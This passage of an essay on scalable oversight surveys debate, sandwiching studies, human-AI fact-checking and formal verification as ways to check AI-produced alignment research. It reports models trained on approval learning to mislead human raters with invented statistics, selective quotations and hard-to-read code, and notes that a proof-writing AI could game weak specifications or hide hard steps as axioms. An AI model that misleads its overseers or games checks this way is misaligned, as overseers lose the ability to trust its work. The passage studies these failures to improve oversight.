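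With AI judges, a panel of seven was no better than a panel of three. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, these figures were 18.7 and 25.8 per cent respectively. The judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

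### Debates about research judgements

The mathematics problems in these experiments have one correct answer, the statements about science are true or false, and the detective stories have a known culprit. A critic can usually point to something definite, such as an incorrect line of algebra or a piece of evidence that doesn't fit. The alignment research tasks that people doubt humans can check often have neither a clear answer nor a definite flaw for a critic to point to.

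A debate could address how much a technique that exposes deception in a small model deliberately trained to deceive reveals about a far more capable one. The proposer could divide this into smaller questions, such as whether the two models deceive in similar ways and whether the technique depends on how the small model was trained. The critic could pick one of these for the proposer to divide again. But someone would still have to decide whether the models are similar enough for the result to carry over. If people tend to overestimate the similarity, a proposer with a false claim could win, and a longer debate might only lead to another question on which they make the same mistake.

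The theory doesn't remove this problem. Li and colleagues, like earlier theorists, represent human judgement as an oracle that the protocol can consult for answers to individual questions. The proofs show how to reach the conclusion that follows from the oracle's answers while asking for only a few of them. If the answers are systematically wrong, the conclusion can be wrong too, even when both debaters play perfectly.

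Kenton and colleagues also scored only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could count as correct. Reviewers of alignment research often need to check the reasoning itself. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to distinguish persuasive arguments from sound ones when no objective answer exists.

Debate might still help with many fuzzy tasks. Elasky and colleagues suggest that it could expose a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment. A reviewer who had missed such a flaw might recognise it once a critic named it. The researchers haven't tested this, and their two conditions would be hard to measure where nobody knows the right answer.

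Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose to train small models by debate on fuzzy tasks, using a more powerful AI judge's opinions in place of the missing correct answers. This could show whether debate brings a weak judge closer to the opinion of a stronger one. But both judges could be wrong in the same way on a question that is hard to supervise.

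## What non-experts achieve with AI help

Most of the judges in the debate experiments were AI models. Sandwiching experiments test whether people can oversee a system that knows more than they do.

### Putting a model between two groups of people

Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The non-experts understand the task but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The experts could do the task themselves but take no part until the end.

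Cotra's example is whether people with no medical training can get only sound medical advice from a language model, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. The model has absorbed far more medical research than any doctor, but also debunked studies and uninformed social media posts.

Non-experts working with an AI are in much the same position as researchers overseeing an AI beyond human level. They have a capable system that they can't fully trust, and no sure way to tell when it is wrong, but in their case experts can tell them afterwards. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the research as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting their approach until they are convinced that the model is doing the task well. In the outer loop, the experts score the result, and the researchers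 improve the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time, with no experts to correct it.

### Exam questions and short stories

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also ran an early, simplified experiment of this kind. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and published answers took the place of the experts.

Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each question, which is too little time to read the story. Each person answered some questions alone and others with a chat assistant.

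| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On the exam questions, participants asked the model for facts and definitions before they asked for an answer. Some also asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to spot contradictions. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

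Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody overseeing a more advanced AI could expect. The researchers also excluded one person from each group who, working without the model's help, had scored higher than the model. The teams were overconfident. When their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time on the exam questions and 88 per cent on the stories.

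### Why a team has to beat two baselines

Suppose a person answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, an AI answers 85 per cent correctly, and the two together reach 80 per cent. The person has gained 20 points over working alone, but would have scored 85 per cent by copying every AI answer. Their checking made the results worse, because they changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

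A study of people working with AI has to compare the team with the model alone as well as with the unaided person. Otherwise it could report a success even when people would have done better by simply accepting the model's answers. Teams often fail to beat the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to come out ahead when the people were better than the AI to begin with, whereas sandwiching is meant to imitate situations where the AI is better than the people.

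The teams in Bowman and colleagues' experiment beat both baselines. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a disappointing explanation for the result on the exam questions. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Say a person knows the answers to 43 per cent of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they score

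0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57

Now they take the model's answer whenever they would have guessed. These are probably harder questions, so assume that the model gets 56 per cent of them right, compared with 66 per cent overall. Together they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.56 ≈ 0.75

Both results match the experiment, yet this person never assessed the model's output and corrected its errors only where they already knew the answer. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the team's score equals the model's, because the person corrects none of its errors.

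The transcripts give this explanation some support. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, though, so this isn't conclusive. The pattern was also absent from the story questions, where participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. The story questions are therefore better evidence that people can check a model, but participants had the text in front of them and could search it for a quotation.

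### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions they were unlikely to know the answer to. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation of the invented language Lojban. Participants read GPT-4's answer, which they knew would usually but not always be right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

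GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants with the list scored 73 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, although their confidence rose more for correct answers. When they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4, many took that as confirmation.

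Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but it can be weak. Suppose a reader starts out 75 per cent confident, and that a search turns up a contradiction for 30 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise to

(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.80

If they find a contradiction, it should fall to about 0.33. Across all the wrong answers, their average confidence should be

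0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.66

So someone who weighs the evidence correctly may become surer of some wrong answers, but should become less sure of wrong answers on average. The participants became surer on average, which suggests that they overlooked contradictions or gave too much weight to finding none. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

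The lists may have been part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of the listed points would help a non-expert find the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to stronger methods, such as debates of several rounds. But they knew of no published study in which any such method had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model arguing for its own answer. (In Carro and colleagues' human debates, the researchers assigned each AI a side, so the judges had no single answer to defer to.)

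### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might over-rely on the AI by always deferring to it. Researchers can detect over-reliance by comparing people who had the AI's help with people who didn't, using only the cases the AI gets wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checking by human raters and an AI. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes the set-up as a kind of sandwich, with the AI fact-checker between ordinary raters and experts. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They were right 75.1 per cent of the time on average, and the AI was right 87.7 per cent.

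Asking people to check everything would therefore have made the results worse. Instead, the researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used human ratings only where at most 62 per cent of the valid runs agreed. The AI got 60.5 per cent of these 280 sentences right, while a majority vote of unaided raters got 71.3 per cent right.

The researchers then varied what the raters could see. The most useful version showed search results and quotations from web pages but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached about 85 per cent when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it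 was wrong.

Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when evidence-assisted raters voted on the uncertain sentences and the AI decided the rest. This beats both baselines, although the researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same data, and some raters had practised in earlier rounds. The AI alone made about 236 errors, and the combination made about 170. Roughly 125 of those 170 were in sentences on which the AI was confident, so the procedure did not use human judgement on them.

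The evidence also stopped making a measurable difference as raters gained experience. In a later round, they were right 82.7 per cent of the time without help, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

### Help that hides the AI's errors

An aid can also raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many of the items resembled real oversight work, such as detecting deception or deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe.

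Groups of three unaided people got 62.5 per cent of the items right, and Claude Sonnet got 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of the items, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 per cent.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave its three most likely answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was most confident about.

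| | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Sonnet got about 1,370 items wrong. People answered roughly 500 of these correctly without help, but only about 280 with Sonnet's three suggestions. The overall score barely changed because people did better with help on the items Sonnet got right. On unsafe detailed plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and to 84.9 per cent with Gemini's.

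Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the difference. The columns also use the answers each model gave on its own, which could differ from what it suggested to raters. But the raters' behaviour also suggests that the help had an effect. On one set of questions, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, only 11 per cent of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one. Gemini had usually filled in every answer in advance, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of doing their own. Likewise, the contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews seldom added bugs it had missed.

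Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between human and AI answers after the fact, across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and rating condition. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two sources was better. Jain and colleagues' approach worked because their AI's confidence was a good guide to where it was wrong, but developers can't assume this will hold for other tasks.

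### Steering a model through many small choices

People can also give guidance before the AI does the work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, designed a system for users who want a website but can't write a professional specification. The system divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also say they don't know or don't care. Each answer influences later questions, and at the end the system writes the full requirements document.

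The researchers scored each document by the share of the user's intended requirements that it met. With GPT-5, the score rose from 0.50 after an ordinary conversation to 0.67. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 0.36 to 0.55.

However, another AI model simulated nearly all of these non-expert users, and it had the complete list of intended requirements, whereas a real client may not know what they want until they see it. One real person tried the system on ten projects, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

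The study also doesn't measure how well users detect errors. Users are the authority on what they want from a website, so their choice between two layouts can't be wrong in the way a judgement about a safety test can. A similar system might help a research lead tell an agent which behaviours to test for, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the finished test was valid.

### Models that learn to win approval

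In these experiments, nobody had trained the AI specifically to convince the people checking it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, using automatic rewards that imitated human approval. People then judged outputs from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

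After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the share that was correct barely rose. For questions about stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one training reward and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. They also wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few simple tests people tried.

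Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that more than 85 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which graded the answers, never saw the stories. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

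Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two story experiments, using a newer model that could read the whole text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on those problems.

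Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check long sources.

The original study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading. It does show that people accept many more wrong answers from a model trained with a grader that couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to fool an AI judge that could see the whole problem, so models can learn to mislead even when no text is missing.

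### A sandwiching study of alignment research

Sandwiching requires experts, or at least an answer key, and Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. Most participants also spent only minutes on each item, while reviewing an alignment project could take days.

A closer test would recruit machine learning engineers who had never worked on alignment. They would review complete projects by AI agents, including the code, transcripts and conclusions. One project might conclude that a new training method makes a model more honest. Alignment researchers would first spend weeks establishing which conclusions were sound. The engineers would not see these answers during the study.

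Some engineers would work alone, and others would have a critic, a debate, or evidence without a verdict. The researchers would compare each group's results with those from simply accepting the AI's conclusions. They would report how many unsound projects each group caught separately from how many sound ones it rejected, because an average could hide the loss that Shi and colleagues found. They could also repeat the study with agents trained to win the engineers' approval.

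Each group would need about 100 reviews of unsound projects for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share caught. Adding an equal number of reviews of sound projects, at two days per review, would bring the total to about 400 working days per group.

The experts' answers would also be less reliable on hard-to-supervise questions, so an engineer who judged such a question correctly could be marked wrong.

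## How much of the work machine-checked proofs can take over

Critics, debates and AI advice all require a person or a weaker model to judge an argument that a more capable system wrote. A machine-checked proof doesn't, because a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before it and rejects the proof if any step fails.

The AI that writes the proof can therefore be far more capable than the people who rely on it, and it can also be unreliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. In principle the AI could even be dishonest, because the checker rejects invalid steps whatever the AI's intent.

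### What the kernel checks

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Lean and Rocq are two examples. Each has a kernel, a small piece of code that checks every step against the rules of logic. The rest of the software can have bugs without letting a false theorem through, because every proof still has to pass the kernel.

A bug in the kernel would be more serious, and Lean has had bugs. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. The same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

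In November 2026, mathematicians had to rely on machine checking for one of their most famous problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved it with Claude. Instead of a conventional paper, he published about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could check by hand. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the result.

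### What people still have to read

People still have to check that the specification is the one they wanted, which means reading it, the definitions of its terms and any assumptions.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, this takes a minute. The specification is

for all whole numbers a, b, c ≥ 1 and n ≥ 3: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

and the reader only has to know what whole numbers, addition and powers are.

Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly wrote "≥ 0" instead of "≥ 1" for a, b and c. The statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so no AI could prove it, and the failure would lead people to the mistake. If they instead limited n to multiples of 4, the kernel would accept a proof, but only of a case that Fermat himself could prove in the seventeenth century. People tend to notice quickly when a specification is too strong, because the proof fails, but not when it is too weak.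 An AI rewarded for every accepted proof would also benefit from choosing weak specifications, so developers shouldn't let it write its own without review.

Assumptions need the same attention. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so an AI could declare the hard part of a problem an axiom and prove the rest. The Ethereum Foundation examined the Lean proofs for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and listed what the proofs took for granted. The developers' announcement had already named several assumptions, including that they had correctly translated the official description of the processor and that certain lookup tables were correct. These assumptions don't mean that the proofs are wrong, but someone who heard only that SP1 was "formally verified" wouldn't know which parts to worry about.

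Definitions can be the largest part of what a person has to read. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how a researcher had Claude Code formalize a 2009 paper he had co-written on concurrent programs. Definitions made up more than 60 per cent of the resulting Lean code. Claude occasionally misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error in Lean, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and relied on those comments later. The researcher trusted the theorems but thought he would need an arduous audit to be certain about the whole formalization. Models have improved a great deal since this was done in 2025, but a better prover doesn't make it any easier for Lean to detect a wrong definition.

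*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* disputes that a proof protects people from a dishonest prover, and points to the gap between a piece of software and the formal model that the proof is about. One reader replied that programmers can narrow the gap by writing the software in Lean from the start. That would help with new programs, but most AI research runs on software that already exists in other languages.

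### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. In 2024, mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began formalizing the proof in Lean, which they expected to take years.

Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the final proof uses 29,511 theorems and runs to about 13 million lines. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics, though they sometimes suggested what to work on next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving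 to a platform that recorded every statement and its dependencies.

Lean accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved. The team also ran two external checkers. Nanoda is a separate implementation of Lean's kernel, and comparator confirmed that the final theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. People had written Mathlib's statement independently of the run, so the match guards against an AI proving something that only looks like the goal.

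Hardly anyone needs to read the other 13 million lines to trust the result. The proof uses advanced objects such as modular forms, and an agent could have defined one incorrectly. That mistake might have blocked the proof, but it couldn't have made the final theorem false, because the theorem mentions only whole numbers.

Before trying to prove a statement, the agents usually had others check that it was true, which caught several false ones early and saved the work of trying to prove them. A statement can also be true only because its conditions can never be met. On the seventh day, Claude noticed that this might be the case for one lemma at some values. It did no harm in this proof, but the kernel would also accept a theorem that a model is safe under conditions that can never occur, and a developer would learn nothing from it.

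Most theorems about alignment would be harder to read than Fermat's Last Theorem. A theorem that a training method makes models more honest would have to define models, training and honesty, and people would need to check each definition. Their situation would be much closer to the Galois researcher's than to Buzzard's.

### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

Programs are a more practical target for alignment teams, which depend on a lot of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on many generated inputs and watching for crashes.

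Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from these existing tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 points at which a test enters a library. For each one, the specification is roughly

for every input x smaller than 64 MB: the program ends normally on x

where "normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers built into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their total length in the headline. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs that it found on the way.

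An image library could display every photograph upside down and still meet this specification. The proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time, uses a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. A library may have other bugs in code that the 239 tests don't reach.

Proofs like these could rule out some failures in an alignment team's tools for loading data or storing results. They wouldn't have helped with the test file whose name told the model what the test was for, because that program would have ended normally too.

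### One specification for many programs

If people have to write and read a new specification for every program, proofs only move the bottleneck to the specifications. Theorem claims to have a way round this for some kinds of work. Its *lf-lean* translates all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and formal reasoning, from Rocq to Lean. Theorem built a generator that takes each original statement and produces the theorem a correct translation has to satisfy, so nobody had to write 1,276 specifications.

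An AI then translates the Rocq original into Lean, another tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, and the AI proves that the result is equivalent to the original. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem, and adds no unsupported assumptions. If the proof fails, the AI tries again.

Models translated 97 per cent of the statements without help. People spent about 15 hours on six very difficult ones, not counting the time spent building the generator, and the models then completed the remaining 33, which had depended on those six. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken a person 2.75 years. The 25,000 lines of translated Lean required about 215,000 lines of proofs, which the kernel checked so that people didn't have to.

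Theorem argues that human oversight can therefore stay constant as the amount of code grows. If reviewing one specification takes half an hour and reviewing the generator takes 40 hours, reviewing all 1,276 specifications would take 638 hours. Reviewing the generator instead would save time after the first 80 specifications, and the next ten thousand would need no further review.

But the people who review the generator have to get it right. One natural definition calls two things equivalent if each can be turned into the other and back with nothing lost. This works well for data, but it makes all true statements equivalent, so "true" would count as a correct translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem avoided this by also requiring the parts of the two statements to correspond. If the reviewers had missed the problem, the grader could have accepted bad translations throughout the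 book even though every proof was valid.

The approach also suits only tasks where the new code should do the same as the old, such as translating a program or making it faster. Alignment researchers do some of this, such as when they move an evaluation to a new system. But an exact translation of a misleading evaluation will be just as misleading. A new experiment also has no earlier version for the AI to match.

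### Proving that no test item is in the training data

Suppose a team has a set of scenarios for testing whether a model deceives its users. If the model saw the scenarios in training, a good score may show only that it remembers them. The team asks an AI to write a filter that removes any training document containing one of the scenarios, and to prove that the filter works.

Let T be the set of test items, D the original training documents, and F(D, T) the documents that the filter keeps. Write t ⊑ d if the text of item t appears somewhere in document d. The obvious specification is that no document the filter keeps contains a test item:

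for all d in F(D, T) and all t in T: not (t ⊑ d)

A filter that deletes every document meets this specification perfectly. The team also has to say that the filter keeps everything else:

d is in F(D, T) if and only if d is in D and there is no t in T with t ⊑ d

This is now a good specification of a simple filter. A person can read it in a minute, and the proof covers every possible set of documents, including sets far too large to search by hand.

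The filter still misses a copy of a test item with one extra space. The team could make the filter ignore spaces and punctuation, but a copy with one changed word would get through. They might then remove any document that shares a run of 13 words with a test item. An item of m words has m − 12 such runs, so a 12-word item has none, and the filter would keep an exact copy of it.

Paraphrases are harder. A test item might read, "You learn that the company will replace you tomorrow. Do you copy your files to another server?" A training document might contain a story about an assistant that finds out it will be retired in the morning and wonders whether to save itself elsewhere. The two share no long run of words, but a model that had read the story could recognise the test. A French translation of the item, or a forum post that gave away only the expected answer, would cause the same problem.

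The team would like to prove that no remaining document paraphrases a test item, but first they need a definition of a paraphrase. They could use a neural network that scores how similar two texts are, s(t, d), and require

s(t, d) < 0.8 for every test item t and every document d that the filter keeps

An AI can prove that a filter enforces this rule, but the proof doesn't show that documents scoring below 0.8 are free of paraphrases. That depends on the network, and the team can only check it by reading a sample of those documents. Even with a perfect definition, the proof would cover only the documents in D, not extra training examples that another team added a week later.

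The proof is still useful because reviewers no longer need to look for mistakes in the filter's code and can spend that time on paraphrases and missing data.

### Finding the rule that the code should follow

For many programs, nobody has written down what the code should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studied logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in older versions of open-source programs. In one method, it wrote informal proofs that the code was correct, without using a proof assistant.

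*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this method found 8 of the 21 bugs when Claude had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. Supplying the rules also raised the number found by the same model's ordinary code review from 11 to 20.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much a specification would help in practice. The researchers knew which rule each bug broke, so the rule they gave Claude was also a strong hint about where to look. Newer models could also recall many of the older bugs, which may have helped in both conditions. Even so, Claude was clearly able to find all 21 errors, and it missed more than half when it didn't know what the code was supposed to do.

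Proofs are quickly getting cheaper. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, while a similar job once took three specialists five months. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. AI can help with both, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft warn in the Inc. Russia article that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security.

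Formally verified code can still have bugs. The software-testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but isn't reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, writes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

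Anthropic's FlashProve produces cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply, so an outside evaluator could confirm that a company is serving the model they tested. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean. But the system exists in three versions, in the paper, in Lean and in the code that runs, and a mismatch between them is another possible source of error. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team won't promise that all three agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the intended design by hand. The code that produces the cryptographic proofs isn't formally verified, so people audit it in the usual way.

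### Which alignment work proofs can reach

Proofs can take over quite different amounts of the checking in different parts of alignment research.

| Work | What a proof can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Research code | The program meets its specification | Whether the experiment measures what they care about |
| Theorems about training or oversight | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions fit real AI systems |
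| Small neural networks | The output stays within a bound for a stated range of inputs | Whether the bound and the range matter in practice |
| Claims such as "this model is honest" | Nothing yet, because there is no accepted specification | The whole claim |

Proof assistants can save experts the most time on theorems. If an AI produces a 200-page argument that some training method converges to honest behaviour, Lean could confirm every step overnight. Reviewers would then read only the assumptions and the conclusion. The assumptions may still be hard to assess. For example, the theorems about debate take the human judge's answers to individual questions as given.

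Proofs about neural networks run into trouble with size. Consider a network with two units and one input x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Neither term can exceed 1, so f(x) is at most 2. This bound is quick to work out but too loose. Finding the exact maximum requires treating positive and negative x separately. The second term is zero when x is positive and the first is zero when x is negative, so f(x) is never more than 1. A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which at 300 units is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools can skip most of these cases and handle networks of moderate size, but frontier language models have billions of parameters or more.

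A proof that a model is honest has a more basic obstacle. One might try to write the specification as

for every question q: answer(M, q) = belief(M, q)

Running a model gives its answers, but a proof that those answers are honest would also need a definition of what the model believes, and there is no accepted one. Researchers could replace "belief" with the reading from a tool that interprets the network's internal activity, and an AI might then prove something about how the answers relate to the readings. People would still have to decide whether the tool reads beliefs correctly, and that is the kind of hard-to-supervise task they hoped the proof would remove. Weaker specifications are easy to satisfy in useless ways. For example, a model that refuses every question meets the requirement that it never assert anything it believes to be false.

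### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think proofs can support claims about the safety of advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

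For an AI that controls the water level in a reservoir, the world model would describe rainfall, the valves and the flow of water, and the specification would set a maximum level. The verifier would then show that the AI's commands never let the water rise above that level, or do so with at most a tiny probability, and nobody would need to know the AI's goals for this.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks people promise too much for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the tools to verify. Researchers also can't simplify the problem by treating the model's numbers as exact real numbers, because computers round them and the rounding sometimes causes errors.

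He also argues that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather that time went into working out directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA is safe for humans. He describes this as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does and so couldn't write the world model.

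Andrew Dickson similarly objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replies that known physics already describes everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can build on the formal models of their own fields. Even if he is right about the physics, nobody can calculate from the behaviour of particles how a person will react to a persuasive message. A world model that predicts this would have to come from psychology, where the rules are much less certain.

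A proof can't make up for a doubtful world model. Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right. Reviewers think there is a 5 per cent chance that it leaves out something important, and that harm would follow in one of ten such cases. The overall risk is then about

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

or 1 in 200. If the AI improved the proof until the first number was one in a billion, the answer would be almost exactly the same.

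Omohundro has a better answer for systems designed from the start to be verifiable. An untrusted AI could propose a circuit or program along with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple trusted system would check the proof before anyone used the design. He has said that he focuses on protecting infrastructure against AI attacks, for example by removing security holes from software and building hardware that doesn't leak secrets. Engineers have some hope of modelling a chip completely. The results on Fermat's Last Theorem and the 123 libraries also support his forecast that AI would soon write such proofs cheaply.

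This doesn't extend easily to an AI that acts freely in the world. A program can provably protect its own memory and still send an ordinary request that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe that server and every other system the program might reach.

Hatfield-Dodds would welcome more verified software, but doubts that people can rely on it instead of making capable AI safe. He expects people to keep using machine learning because it will continue to outperform explicit programs at many tasks. A tool that only gives advice also becomes an agent once somebody writes a loop that carries out the advice. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can answer some of these points for closed systems, but none of their examples provides a specification of honesty.

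### Agarwal's limits on verification

Even with a specification, a verifier might face limits that no engineering could remove. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, considers a procedure that looks at an AI system and decides whether to certify it as aligned. Agarwal asks for three properties:

- Soundness: the procedure never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all possible inputs.
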